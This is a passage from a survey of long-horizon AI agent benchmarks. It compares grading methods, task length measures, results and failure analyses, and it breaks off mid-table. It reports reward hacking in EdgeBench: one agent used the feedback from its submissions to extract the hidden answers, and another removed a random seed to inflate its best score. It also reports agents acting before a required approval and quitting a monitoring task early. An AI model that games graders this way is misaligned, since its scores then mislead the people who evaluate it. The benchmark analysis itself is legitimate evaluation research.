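*LH-Bench* (Gupta and Chandwani, 2026) tests two kinds of work where quality is partly a matter of judgment. In the first, the agent turns a design made in Figma, a program for designing interfaces, into a working website. The 33 designs range from a single screen to more than 70, and a database query can't determine whether a website looks the way its designer intended. In the second, the agent uses a collection of source documents to produce 183 chapters for 41 courses, as videos, animations or presentations. It also has to make requested revisions, such as adding a comparison of two methods, without redoing the whole chapter.

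Experts write a procedure for each kind of work, listing the recommended order of steps, common mistakes and the criteria for completion. The agent receives this procedure as guidance, and LLM judges grade the run against the same steps. When building a website, for example, the agent should record the design's reusable styles, such as colors, before it builds any components. A judge can check this from the order of events in the log, without having to decide whether the agent planned well.

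Three models from different developers score the process from 1 to 5, and another model compares screenshots of the finished website with the original design. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 averaged 3.27 on process, Codex with GPT-5.2 3.16 and Google's Gemini CLI 2.80. All three were weakest at recording the reusable styles. Agents that skipped this step then made mistakes in the finished pages.

In the logs, agents corrected 415 of 590 errors, or 70%. They fixed more than 85% of syntax, type and build errors, where the error message identifies the problem, but only one of six configuration errors, where the message was ambiguous. The Claude Code and Gemini CLI harnesses automatically checked each preview of the website and returned a diagnosis, while Codex did not. Agents used the preview in 5 of 34 Codex runs, compared with all 30 Gemini CLI runs. Part of the difference in scores may therefore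 come from the setup.

The written procedure probably helps, although the evidence is limited. Gupta and Chandwani repeated seven runs without it, and only two produced a website that could go online.

### Agents' Last Exam

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) consists of work whose results a program can usually check. More than 250 experts contributed projects they had already completed, many of which took days or weeks. The benchmark has 1,490 tasks from 55 fields, including finance, law, manufacturing and film production, although 323 were still awaiting final checks in June 2026. Most tasks are private to keep them out of training data.

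Agents get a virtual computer with the files and professional software for the job, but no surrounding company. The most common grader has two stages. In a manufacturing task, for example, the agent writes instructions for a cutting machine. The grader gives a score of zero if the tool would collide with anything. Otherwise, it measures how closely the finished surface would match the intended one. Other graders compare spreadsheets within set tolerances or run the same inputs through a program and a reference version.

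In the original paper, GPT-5.5 in Codex did best, fully solving 24% of the public tasks. No configuration solved more than one of the 38 hardest tasks. Sun and colleagues also classified the failures of Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, and found that about three-quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. Agents often wrote their own scripts where a professional would have used specialized software. About a third of the public tasks are meant mainly for graphical programs, but most agents rarely used such programs.

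Scores have since risen considerably. Snorkel AI's archived leaderboard *Agents' Last Exam* covers 147 public tasks and lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 38.2% and GPT-6 Astra at 34.2%. *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* covers a revised set of 122 tasks. In late November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led it with 45.9%, followed by Moonshot AI's Kimi 3.1 Pro and Opus 5.5, both with 43.4%, and GPT-6 Astra with 42.6%. The revised set seems easier, because Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored five and eight points higher on it. The rise from 24% in June to 46% in November therefore overstates the progress. Snorkel AI publishes both leaderboards and helps fund the benchmark.

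*OdysseyBench* combines office tasks based on real use cases with synthesized ones, which are easier to produce in large numbers. *AgencyBench* bases its tasks on people's daily use of AI, and each takes about 90 tool calls. In *OccuBench*, a language model simulates the environment by generating the response to each tool call. This lets designers cover occupations whose software they could not install. But no real database records changes, so the simulator has to keep track of them all, and its errors can look like the agent's.

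### Exact checks or judgment

Sun and colleagues reject a task if the only way to grade it is to ask a model whether the result looks correct. In the few cases where a program isn't enough, such as video clips, they ask a model narrow yes-or-no questions about what is visible, and code turns the answers into a score. Gupta and Chandwani argue that pass-or-fail checks are too crude for much of office work. A website can run without errors and still ignore the company's design rules, and a tutorial can read well without being based on its sources.

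An exact check gives the same result every time, but it covers only what its writer thought to test. In one task described by Artificial Analysis, an agent preparing for an audit has to create a folder with four documents, including financial records with $47.2 million in revenue, share the folder with two auditors, mark two incidents as resolved and delete an obsolete budget report. The five checks confirm that both incidents are resolved, that the folder exists and contains exactly four files, and that the auditors have permission to view it. An agent that closes the incidents instead of resolving them scores zero. As described, none of the checks covers the revenue figures or the deletion of the budget report, so an agent could get both wrong and still pass.

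Exact checks also influence which tasks a benchmark includes. Sun and colleagues give "design an RPG game with monsters" as an example of an unsuitable task, because it has no objective target. They would accept a task to reproduce an existing game, since a program can compare the maps and characters. Reproducing a game is easier to grade because someone has already made the creative decisions. High scores on such tasks are therefore good evidence that an agent can carry out a specification, but only weak evidence that it could write one.

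Model judges can grade the first kind of task, but their agreement figures are mixed. Gupta and Chandwani report kappa, which compares the observed agreement *p*ₒ with the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

If two graders each pass half of all runs, they would agree on 50% of runs by chance. A kappa of 0.46 then corresponds to 73% agreement, 0.60 to 80% and 0.08 to 54%. Gupta and Chandwani's scores use a five-point scale, on which large disagreements count more than small ones, so these percentages are only a rough guide.

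The three judges graded 92 website runs with an average kappa of 0.46 using criteria written by a language model, and 0.60 using the experts' criteria on the same runs. Gupta and Chandwani credit the experts for the higher agreement, but the number of criteria also fell from eight to four, and judges may agree more because they have fewer distinctions to make.

Agreement between models does not show that their scores are accurate. A human expert also compared the websites, without knowing which agent had built them. On individual runs, the expert's ratings agreed with the models' scores barely more than chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.08 for the finished website and 0.06 for the process. For the courses, the model's preferences matched those of human experts in at most 52% of paired comparisons.

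The overall rankings agreed better. The expert and the models, including Google's own, all put Gemini CLI last on websites. The models put Claude Code slightly ahead of Codex on process, but the expert's preferences did not separate the two. On the courses, people and the model both ranked Claude Code first. People liked the chapters by Codex and Gemini CLI equally, while the model ranked Gemini CLI's higher, probably because it gave too much weight to polish and too little to accuracy.

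The low kappa may partly reflect the expert's taste, since only one person rated the websites and nobody knows how closely two experts would have agreed. Agreement also depends on what the judge is asked to do. Wang, Bai and colleagues' judge agreed with people far more closely, but it labeled why runs failed, a task with more definite answers than rating a design. Scores like those in LH-Bench can separate systems that differ a lot, but until more experts have rated the same work, they are a poor basis for deciding whether a particular website is good enough to deliver. Even a website that passed, with 4 out of 5, needed another round of engineering work, and 40% of the websites that won a comparison scored below 4.

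### Steps, tool calls, tokens and hours

These benchmarks all call their tasks long, but they measure length in different units. Some describe the required horizon, and others the realized one.

| Benchmark | Length of a task | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| EnterpriseOps-Gym | 9 steps on average, 34 at most | Tool calls in an expert's solution |
| World of Workflows | 13 steps on average | Steps in the task |
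| LH-Bench, websites | 70 to 98 tool calls on average, depending on the agent | Agents' calls, including failed ones |
| AgencyBench | About 90 tool calls and a million tokens | Agents' use |
| Agents' Last Exam | Often days or weeks of work | Experts' time on the original project |

Step counts in EnterpriseOps-Gym and WorkArena++ aren't directly comparable because the steps differ in size. WorkArena++, an earlier benchmark in which agents operate ServiceNow's web pages, has tasks of 30 to 50 steps, three to five times as many as those in EnterpriseOps-Gym. But a single tool call in EnterpriseOps-Gym can replace all the clicks needed to fill in and submit a form in WorkArena++.

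Tokens are even harder to convert into steps. Because the harness resends the history at every turn, the total grows much faster than the number of turns. If each turn adds *k* tokens and nothing is summarized, an agent reads *k* tokens in the first turn, 2*k* in the second and *nk* in the *n*th. The total is:

*k* × *n*(*n* + 1) / 2

If each turn's input includes all earlier turns, 90 turns that add 250 tokens each use about a million input tokens in total. So do 13 turns that add 11,000 tokens each, which could happen if every reply contained a long audit log. A 13-step task and a million-token task may therefore be the same length, or one may be several times longer than the other.

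A task's length in tokens also depends on the harness. On the 67 easiest public tasks of Agents' Last Exam, GPT-5.5 used 550 million tokens in Codex, more than nine times the 58 million it used in Cursor, a programming tool with its own agent. Its pass rates were 38% in Codex and 32% in Cursor.

The time agents take also varies. On the November leaderboard, Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 solved the same share of tasks, but Kimi took 61 hours for the whole set, or about 30 minutes per task, while Opus took 177 hours, or about 87 minutes per task. The tasks are based on projects that often took experts days or weeks.

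The experts' step counts in EnterpriseOps-Gym come closest to measuring the horizon a task requires, because they don't depend on the agent, but they don't show how many steps must happen in sequence. Claude Opus 4.8 solved the audit task with 12 tool calls in four turns. It created the folder and looked up the incidents and files in one turn, and wrote all four documents, resolved both incidents and deleted the old report in another. By Huang and colleagues' measure, the depth of this task is probably no more than four, although an employee would do the same work as a dozen separate jobs.

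## Long runs of operating, waiting and learning

Most of the science and office tasks described so far end when the agent hands in its result. An agent that runs a shop has no final result to hand in and works until somebody stops it. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses two terms from reinforcement learning for this difference. An episodic task has a final state, such as a repaired program or a closed support case, and the score depends on reaching it. A continuing task has no final state, so the run stops when the time or budget runs out, and the score is whatever the agent has accumulated by then.

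In a continuing run, the agent's earlier decisions keep affecting it. For example, stock it bought in January still incurs storage fees in May. The agent also has to notice events it didn't cause, such as a storm that changes what customers buy. It faces similar situations repeatedly, so it can learn from the results. Designers can build some of this into an episodic task, as Zhu and colleagues do with their timed corrections, but an agent that finishes early avoids any later events.

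### From one vending machine to four online stores

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), the forerunner of the business simulations, had agents run a single vending machine, ordering stock from suppliers and keeping the machine filled over as many as 2,000 messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this well in its best run. In its shortest run, it failed to get its goods into the machine, searched for a support team that didn't exist and sent a notice that the business was closing. The simulation kept charging fees, so the agent sent an emergency email about "Unauthorized Fees After Business Termination". A sequel, Vending-Bench 2, extends the run to a full year and adds dishonest suppliers.

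E-Commerce Bench, released in August 2026, gives the agent ¥100,000 to run up to four stores at once on a simulated Chinese marketplace over the calendar year 2026. The agent chooses among 6,886 products, haggles with suppliers, sets prices, ships orders and handles returns. Most of the data comes from Alibaba's shopping platforms, and most of the researchers work for Alibaba, which also develops the Qwen models.

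Nearly every action takes simulated time. A working day has 600 minutes. Checking the bank balance takes 10 minutes and sending a message to suppliers takes 30. A run lasts 365 simulated days or 4,000 turns, whichever comes first, and no run reached the turn limit. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 432 turns and Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 2,628. When the record of a run reaches 120,000 tokens, the harness deletes the oldest exchanges. The agent is told this in advance and can save up to 20 notes in a separate memory.

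The agent pays for stock immediately, but the revenue from a sale moves to a platform wallet nine days after shipping and reaches the bank only when the agent withdraws it. In one example, an order of 40 units costs ¥2,447 on the first day and brings in its first cash on day 16. The business goes bankrupt if its bank balance stays negative for ten days in a row.

Demand follows a fixed formula. The simulator multiplies a product's base demand by factors for price, weekends, promotions, season, outside events and the store's reputation. It then applies limits on how much a category and a store can sell. If a category has capacity κ and its listed products together attract demand *D*, the category limit reduces each product's sales to this fraction:

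κ / (κ + *D*)

With a capacity of 100, products that attract 300 buyers sell 75 units, and doubling demand to 600 raises sales only to 86. In one benchmark case, the two limits cut expected sales from 128 to 9. An agent that fills its shelves with similar products can therefore end up with stock it can't sell.

Each supplier has a secret lowest price. One of them, Ridge Express, quotes ¥149.81 for a product that sells for ¥199.75, but would go down to ¥101.27. The bargaining score is the agent's margin (the selling price minus the price it pays) divided by the margin it would get at the supplier's lowest price. A deal with Ridge Express at price *p* therefore scores (199.75 − *p*) / 98.48, and accepting the first quote without bargaining scores 0.51. Of the 576 suppliers, 152 are fraudulent. Some charge inflated prices or sell worthless memberships, while others deliver too little or send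 defective goods.

The main score is the total money in the bank, in the wallet and in transit at the end of the year. It does not include unsold stock.

### Profits, bankruptcies and repeated mistakes

Fan and colleagues ran 18 models five times each. The table shows the five with the highest average, the four that went bankrupt in some of their runs (GPT-5.5 is in both groups), and Claude Opus 4.7, which bargained best.

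| Model | Average final assets | Standard deviation | Order money paid to fraudulent suppliers | Bankrupt runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | ¥1,431,000 | ¥314,000 | 18.5% | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | ¥805,000 | ¥188,000 | 3.5% | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | ¥702,000 | ¥689,000 | 16.6% | 2 of 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | ¥498,000 | ¥231,000 | 5.4% | 0 of 5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max-Preview | ¥416,000 | ¥111,000 | 6.1% | 0 of 5 |
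| Claude Opus 4.7 | ¥259,000 | ¥111,000 | 0.1% | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | ¥258,000 | ¥266,000 | 15.0% | 2 of 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | ¥130,000 | ¥130,000 | 12.6% | 2 of 5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | ¥1,100 | ¥11,000 | 20.1% | 4 of 5 |

Agents usually went bankrupt by buying stock that didn't sell. In one run, Qwen3.5-Plus filled four stores in January and was bankrupt by May. Two GPT-5.5 runs ended on day 17, before any revenue had arrived. Across all runs, the bank balance was negative on 177 mornings, and on 66 of them the agent could have covered the shortfall by withdrawing money already in its wallet.

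Over a year of trading, an agent should also learn what each supplier will accept. To test this, Fan and colleagues compare every repeat order with the lowest price the agent has already paid the same honest supplier for the same item. An agent that pays ¥120, then ¥110, then ¥105 never overpays, while one that pays the same prices in reverse order overpays by ¥5 and then ¥15. Fan and colleagues divide the average overpayment by what it would be if the agent's own prices came in random order, so a value below 1 means the agent tends to improve.

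Only Qwen3.8-Max-Preview (0.83) and Gemini 3.5 Flash (0.92) scored below 1. The median was 1.37, so most agents tended to pay more as the year went on. Part of the increase may come from the suppliers' opening quotes, which change between negotiations and were not recorded. The agents also rarely used their notes (2.1% of all tool calls), and about a third of their catalog and supplier searches repeated an earlier one. They also returned to fraudulent suppliers. Of 1,141 deals with these suppliers, 943 were for an item the agent bought from the same supplier at least twice.

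Fan and colleagues can't tell whether agents fail to learn because the harness deletes old prices, because they neglect their notes, or because they don't draw conclusions from the information they have. A run with no deletions would separate the first explanation from the others.

### When the right action is to wait

In the store simulation, an agent that has nothing to do can skip to the next morning, but an agent watching a mailbox or a share price has to decide how long to wait before looking again. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 100 tasks on copies of ten kinds of website, including email, calendars and share trading. In one task, the agent has to watch a jobs page, apply if a new position mentions the software Kubernetes, and tell the user.

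Each task runs for up to ten minutes while a script plays back events. The decisive event happens at a random time between 10 seconds and 10 minutes after the start. A speed factor stretches or compresses the script by dividing all event times, so with a factor of 0.25, the task takes up to 40 minutes and an event planned for minute 3 happens in minute 12.

The agent ends the run by opening a contact form to notify the user. In 38 tasks, it only has to report the event. It fails if it reports too early or is still watching when the time and a 30-second grace period run out. Another 42 tasks also require an action, such as applying for the job, and a database query checks the result. A late report still passes, but the benchmark records the reaction time, the delay between the event and the report. Needless page refreshes affect only the cost, not the pass rate.

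Under these rules, an agent that always reports after nine and a half minutes would pass about 95% of the 38 reporting tasks without looking at the page. To counter this, the event never happens in the remaining 20 tasks, and the agent passes only if it never reports. An agent that does nothing passes these 20 and fails the other 80.

Maldaner and colleagues compared two tools for waiting. With the first, the agent sleeps for a chosen number of seconds and then checks the page. With the second, the agent describes the event it is waiting for, and a small program checks every second whether the page has changed and calls the model only if it has. The results below are for GPT-5.4 with a low reasoning setting.

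| | Sleep, 10 minutes | Wait for event, 10 minutes | Sleep, 40 minutes | Wait for event, 40 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed | 68% | 75% | 56% | 69% |
| Median cost | $1.17 | $0.23 | $4.65 | $0.48 |
| Median reaction time | 42 seconds | 52 seconds | 39 seconds | 55 seconds |

With the sleep tool, agents often slept for only 5 to 10 seconds at a time, or not at all, so their costs rose with the length of the wait. Most of their failures in the 40-minute version came from giving up early. Agents reported that they had checked the chats and found no message, although their job was to keep watching until one arrived. The two setups differ only in one harness tool, so a low score here doesn't necessarily mean the model can't wait.

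The pass rates are also for an older model, and the tasks don't require constant monitoring. An email stays in the inbox after it arrives, so an agent that stops checking for five minutes misses nothing. Maldaner and colleagues suggest adding events that pass quickly, such as a brief dip in a share price.

### Waiting for a colleague's approval

An agent doing office work often has to wait for another person's decision. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) puts agents into a simulated working day in one of 60 occupations. The agents find unfinished work in their files and inbox without being assigned a task, and more arrives from colleagues during the day. Language models play these colleagues, while a program controls when they act. Each agent turn takes 30 simulated seconds, so a slow model has as much time as a fast one.

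In one task, the agent is the programming director of a TV station, and a network broadcast displaces a local show. The agent must not offer the affected advertiser a new slot until the sales manager has agreed in writing. GPT-6.2 Astra did everything right in one of three runs. In the other two, it offered the slot too early. In one of those, it later tried to retract the offer, but the run still failed because the advertiser had already read the email.

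GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of 11 models, solved 84% of the tasks at least once in three runs, but only 50% all three times. With more reasoning, agents failed to do what they should 30% less often, but failed to hold back only 10% less often. Agents had particular trouble with discretion, the only area in which the average agent did no better than the 54 professionals who worked through the same days.

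Several related benchmarks also simulate stretches of office work. According to Barres et al., ORGWorld covers a single occupation, and its simulated coworkers follow a script. *AutoBuddy* (2026) tests whether an always-on agent discovers what needs doing in an employee's mail, chats and files. Microsoft's *CORPGEN advances AI agents for real work* describes a test that combines up to 46 tasks in one six-hour session.

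### Improvement over 12 hours and more

Unlike these offices, ByteDance's *EdgeBench* (2026) gives the agent a score while it works, because it measures how much agents improve during a run. Its 134 tasks come from science, software engineering, optimization, professional work, formal mathematics and games. Human experts spent an average of 57 hours on each task, and agents get at least 12 hours. Fan and colleagues classify the benchmark as episodic because each task has a goal. But ByteDance chose tasks on which no current agent can reach the maximum score, so in practice a run ends when time runs out.

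Agents get two kinds of feedback. They can run their own tests as often as they like, which is fast but not always reliable. They can also submit their work to a separate judge program, which evaluates it against hidden tests or criteria and returns a score or a diagnosis. The agent can then revise the work and resubmit it. The final score is the best version's score, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | After 2 hours | After 4 hours | After 8 hours | After 12 hours |
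|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 45.7 | 49.8 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 42.1 | 46.3 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 34.0 | 38.0 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 30.4 | 34.9 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 27.1 | 29.9 | 31.0 |

All five models reached more than two-thirds of their 12-hour score within the first two hours. ByteDance's researchers describe the average score *S* after *t* hours with this curve:

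*S*(*t*) = *S*ₘₐₓ / (1 + (*t*ₘᵢ𝒹/*t*)^β)

*S*ₘₐₓ is the score the curve approaches, *t*ₘᵢ𝒹 is the time it takes to reach half that score, and β determines how steeply it rises. The curve has the same S shape as METR's, except that it rises with the agent's working time instead of falling with a human's. If *t*ₘᵢ𝒹 were one hour and β were 1, an agent would reach 67% of the maximum after two hours, 80% after four and 89% after eight.

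The researchers derive the curve from a simple model. Suppose a task consists of many small parts, and each finished part makes others easier, as a working program makes debugging possible. If *x* is the finished share, progress depends on both *x*, which helps with the rest, and 1 − *x*, the share left to do. The rate of progress with respect to the logarithm of time is then β*x*(1 − *x*), and solving this equation gives the curve.

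The curve fits the averages almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.998), and also fits 28-hour runs on 80 tasks and 72-hour runs on 18. When the researchers fitted it to only the first 6.5 hours, it predicted the rest of the 12-hour run to within one point. This is weaker evidence for the theory than it seems, because three other S-shaped curves fit nearly as well, with typical errors of 0.40 points compared with 0.39 for this one. Individual tasks also don't follow the curve closely. They have long plateaus and sudden jumps, which disappear in the average.

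An agent's best score can rise even if it learns nothing, because more attempts give it more chances to get lucky. To separate the two effects, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same 12 hours on 17 tasks in two ways. One continuous run reached an average score of 43.0, while the best of six separate two-hour runs, each starting from nothing, reached 36.1. Building on earlier experience therefore added about seven points over repeated attempts.

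In one recorded run, for example, GPT-5.5 had to use the original measurements to reconstruct the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. Only 27 of its 224 submissions noticeably improved its best score. The judge scored different parts of the analysis separately, so the agent could see that its estimates of the black holes' speed and distance were the weakest part. It worked on these for an hour and made its largest gain of the run. Its best score rose from 42.8 to 67.0 overall.

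Newer models also improve faster. On 18 tasks where all models scored similarly on their first attempt, the gain within two hours doubled about every three months from September 2025. Some of this trend may reflect better knowledge instead of better learning, because models with similar first scores can still differ in their knowledge of a task.

An agent in EdgeBench can always return to its best version, so it loses only time when it tries a bad idea. In the store simulation, an agent can't recover the money it spends on stock that doesn't sell. A high EdgeBench score therefore doesn't show that an agent can cope with mistakes it can't undo.

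### Luck and loopholes

A high profit in a business simulation can reflect luck or a weakness in the simulator rather than skill. E-Commerce Bench rules out most kinds of luck by using the same random seed for all runs, so two agents that take the same actions end the year with exactly the same money. The large differences between runs of the same model come almost entirely from the model's own choices, since only the wording of suppliers' messages and their advertised delivery times can otherwise vary.

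But an unreliable model still needs many runs for an accurate average, and each model had only five. GPT-5.6 Sol's lead of ¥626,000 over Claude Fable 5 is nearly four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. Fable 5's lead over GPT-5.5 is only about a third of its standard error, so those two can't be reliably ranked, and neither can Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.8-Max-Preview. All 90 runs also took place in the same simulated year with the same suppliers. A strategy may have worked because it happened to suit that year, and more runs in the same world wouldn't reveal this, so the designers would need to generate other years and suppliers.

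The most obvious loophole is that a persuasive agent can talk a supplier into a ruinously low price. Fan and colleagues see this risk in both versions of Vending-Bench, where language models play the suppliers. In their own benchmark, a program with fixed rules sets every price, and a language model only puts it into words. If the model states a wrong price, the program rejects the deal.

Even without luck or loopholes, profit can hide bad management. GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most although it paid nearly a fifth of its order money to fraudulent suppliers. It could do so because most of these suppliers still deliver something the agent can sell. A real company might not tolerate this. A simple program's earnings also provide a useful baseline. *AutoVend* (2026) simulates a network of vending machines where every restocking visit costs money, and four of its five language-model agents did worse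 than a program that follows fixed inventory rules.

Learning benchmarks can also be exploited, because the feedback that helps an agent improve can reveal the answers. While developing *EdgeBench*, the researchers found that an agent assigned to predict how a fluid flows around a cylinder had submitted more than 400 versions and used the reported errors to calculate the hidden answers one by one. Its table of answers scored a perfect 1.0, while the best physical model scored 0.165. In a dungeon game where only the best result counted, another agent removed a fixed random seed to make its results more variable. Its best score over 311 submissions was 1,501 and its average was 484. The researchers revised or removed the affected tasks, limited submissions, made some feedback less detailed and tested variable behavior on several hidden seeds. They acknowledge that these measures don't prevent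 every such attack.

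## Controlled experiments that vary task length

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds in all three attempts on half of CoworkerBench's simulated office days, while no agent has yet written a paper that meets every condition in *Into the Unknown*. Its research projects are longer than the office days, but they also differ in subject, tools and grading, so these results can't show how much of the gap comes from length.

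The same confusion can arise within a single benchmark. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCE-Bench*, examined τ²-bench, in which agents help simulated customers. Three models scored between 34% and 49% on its telecom tasks, which average 60 steps, and between 74% and 79% on its retail tasks, which average 27. Length alone doesn't explain the differences between domains, because all three models did worse on the airline tasks than on the retail tasks, even though the airline tasks are slightly shorter, at 25 steps.

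To isolate the effect of task length, researchers have to vary it and hold everything else constant. Some build benchmarks in which a parameter sets the length while the kind of task, the tools and the grader stay the same. Others test agents on the same piece of work alone and inside a longer project, or supply part of the solution and measure what remains difficult.

### A timetable with gaps

AgentCE-Bench, released in April 2026, consists of planning puzzles on a grid with five rows and seven columns. In the course-scheduling version, the rows are days, the columns are time slots, and each of the 35 cells holds a course with a price, a number of credits and a difficulty rating. The generator fills the grid and then empties some of the cells, which the agent must refill. The number of emptied cells, called hidden slots (*H*), sets the task's length.

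Each hidden slot has 25 candidates and its own local constraints, such as a difficulty of at most 4 and a price of at most 460. Global constraints, such as a total price of at most 10,895, apply to the whole grid. Most wrong candidates violate a local constraint, so the agent can rule them out by looking at one slot. The others are decoys, which satisfy the local constraints but make it impossible to satisfy the global ones. The decoy budget, *B*, sets the difficulty of the task.

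In a much smaller puzzle, invented to illustrate this, the grid has two empty slots. The courses already in it cost €700, and the total cost may not exceed €1,000. The course in slot 1 may have a difficulty of at most 3, and the course in slot 2 at most 4.

| Slot | Candidate | Difficulty | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Algebra | 2 | €140 |
| 1 | Botany | 3 | €190 |
| 1 | Chemistry | 5 | €100 |
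| 2 | Drama | 4 | €150 |
| 2 | Economics | 3 | €170 |
| 2 | French | 5 | €90 |

The local constraints rule out Chemistry and French, the two cheapest courses, which leaves four combinations. Algebra and Drama cost €290, Algebra and Economics €310, Botany and Drama €340, and Botany and Economics €360. Only Algebra and Drama fit the agent's €300 budget, so Botany and Economics are decoys.

An agent doesn't see such a table, but it can ask which candidates for a slot meet a condition, such as a price of at most 150. It can also place a candidate and run a limited number of yes-or-no checks. An agent that puts Botany in slot 1 passes the local check and stays under the limit, at €890. The global check fails only when the agent fills slot 2, and the result doesn't show which course to replace.

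If slot *i* has *b*ᵢ decoys, the number of ways to fill the grid that satisfy all local constraints is:

∏ (1 + *b*ᵢ)

Yang and colleagues give an example with five hidden slots and 15 decoys, split 7, 5, 2 and 1 over four of the slots. This leaves 8 × 6 × 3 × 2 = 288 combinations, only one of which is right. To guarantee this, the generator builds the decoys slot by slot. It accepts a new decoy only if, with right answers in all later slots, the decoy breaks a global constraint for every mixture of right answers and decoys in the earlier slots. Any combination that contains decoys has right answers in every slot after its last decoy, so the generator already tested that combination when it added that decoy and found that it fails.

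The formula also shows that *H* and *B* are less independent than Yang and colleagues suggest. Ten decoys in one slot give 11 combinations, but one decoy in each of ten slots gives 2¹⁰, or 1,024. When a puzzle has decoys, adding hidden slots can therefore make it harder as well as longer. The paper also inconsistently describes *B* as a total for the whole puzzle in one place and as a number per slot in another. Neither reading works for its most extreme setting, because one hidden slot with 25 decoys would need 26 candidates.

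### More slots, but not more depth

To confirm that *H* controls length, Yang and colleagues removed all decoys and raised *H* from 1 to 21. The number of steps that three Qwen3.5 models took rose roughly linearly with *H*.

Without decoys, however, only one candidate per slot satisfies the local constraints, and the agent can find it without considering the other slots. If the harness allows several tool calls per turn, an agent could filter the candidates for all 21 slots in one turn and fill the slots in the next. In Huang and colleagues' terms, the work grows with *H* but the depth stays at about two. The experiment therefore shows only that more independent work takes more steps.

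Decoys connect the slots, because the right choice for one depends on the prices in the others. This makes the puzzles harder but not necessarily deeper, since handling the dependence is mostly a matter of reasoning. An agent with enough queries could collect all the prices in a few turns and work out the right combination before placing anything.

The main test covers six kinds of planning: courses, meals, computer parts, shopping, travel and work shifts. Each kind has 54 puzzles, one for each combination of 6 values of *H* and 9 of *B*, for a total of 324. Yang and colleagues ran 13 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The table shows seven of them.

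| Model | Average steps per puzzle | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion parameters | 284 | 0.6% |
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion | 145 | 36.1% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 134 | 46.0% |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion | 175 | 74.7% |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion | 234 | 84.9% |
| GLM-4.7 | 191 | 46.9% |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 454 | 57.1% |

Step counts varied widely between models on the same puzzles. MiniMax M2.1 took more than three times as many steps as the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model.

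The stronger models solved fewer puzzles as *H* or *B* increased. This trend is clear, but the results don't establish a precise breaking point. Each combination of *H* and *B* has only one puzzle of each kind, so one more success changes that combination's result by 17 percentage points.

Yang and colleagues also used this setup to test the effect of unreliable tools, making 10% or 30% of tool calls fail at random for a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model. Its scores fell at every setting, and fell most on puzzles with many hidden slots and decoys. The designers can also generate new puzzles, which helps guard against leaked answers, and raise *H* and *B* once the best models solve nearly everything.

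### The cost of running environments

AgentCE-Bench answers every tool call from a stored file, while most agent benchmarks have to run real or simulated software. Yang and colleagues estimate from published logs that interaction with the environment took 34% of total evaluation time on WebArena and 41% on τ²-bench, where a second language model plays the customer. Most of the 13 models took two to ten hours for all 324 puzzles on a server with eight H200 graphics processors. At that speed, developers could test a model repeatedly during training.

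If interaction with the environment takes 41% of a run's time, removing the environment makes the run at most 1.7 times as fast (1/0.59), and the model still has to read and write just as much text. On long tasks, this text can be the larger expense. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) reports that one complete run of LoopsBench, a benchmark of large programming projects, costs up to $11,354, and attributes this to the number of tokens. The researchers therefore tested a random quarter of the tasks, chosen to preserve the mix of difficulty. Controlled experiments multiply such costs because they need runs at every task length, which helps explain why the cleanest ones use puzzles.

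### Lengthening existing tasks

Wang, Bai and colleagues took a more realistic and less tidy approach in HORIZON, released in April 2026. They started with tasks on websites, operating systems and databases, as well as tasks for a simulated two-armed robot, and lengthened them step by step.

Depth extension inserts necessary steps between the existing ones. On an operating system, for example, the agent might have to make a log file read-only and confirm this before making it writable. Breadth extension joins independent tasks. In one web task, the agent has to find out what customers say about a brush, what the latest cancelled order cost and what the latest pending order cost. The required horizon is then the sum of the separate horizons plus an overhead ε for switching between them and checking earlier results:

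*H*\* = Σ *H*ᵢ\* + ε

Breadth extension lowers success rates through compounding alone. An agent that completes one task 90% of the time would complete all of three unrelated tasks only 73% of the time. Success rates have to fall more steeply than this to be evidence that length itself does harm.

On the robot tasks, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 93% at the shortest level to 41%, 26% and 7% at the next three. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 96% to 26%, 11% and 4%. If the levels contain one to four subtasks, independent failures would have left GPT-5-mini at 74% on the longest tasks rather than 7%. But the robot agent writes its whole plan in advance, as a list of movements, and never sees the results. Each task therefore takes a single turn, so the decline shows a weakness in planning ahead but doesn't measure how agents cope with long interactions.

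Success also dropped sharply in the other domains. The drop came after tasks were lengthened only slightly on websites, and after they were lengthened further on operating systems and databases. For websites and operating systems, Wang, Bai and colleagues started from tasks that GPT-5-mini had solved every time in a trial. This ensures that the original tasks are solvable, but it also exaggerates the first drop for GPT-5-mini, because some tasks will have passed the trial by luck and the model would fail a few of them if it tried them again at the same length. The bias doesn't apply to Claude Sonnet 4, whose results weren't used to select the tasks.

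The 3,132 runs are also unevenly distributed, with 2,146 on operating systems, 767 on websites, 135 with the robot and 84 on databases. Comparisons between operating systems and databases therefore depend on very few database runs.

### Seven types of failure

Wang, Bai and colleagues also studied why agents fail at longer tasks. They sorted failures into seven types, based on earlier research and a method engineers use to analyze manufacturing risks.

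| Type | Example |
|---|---|
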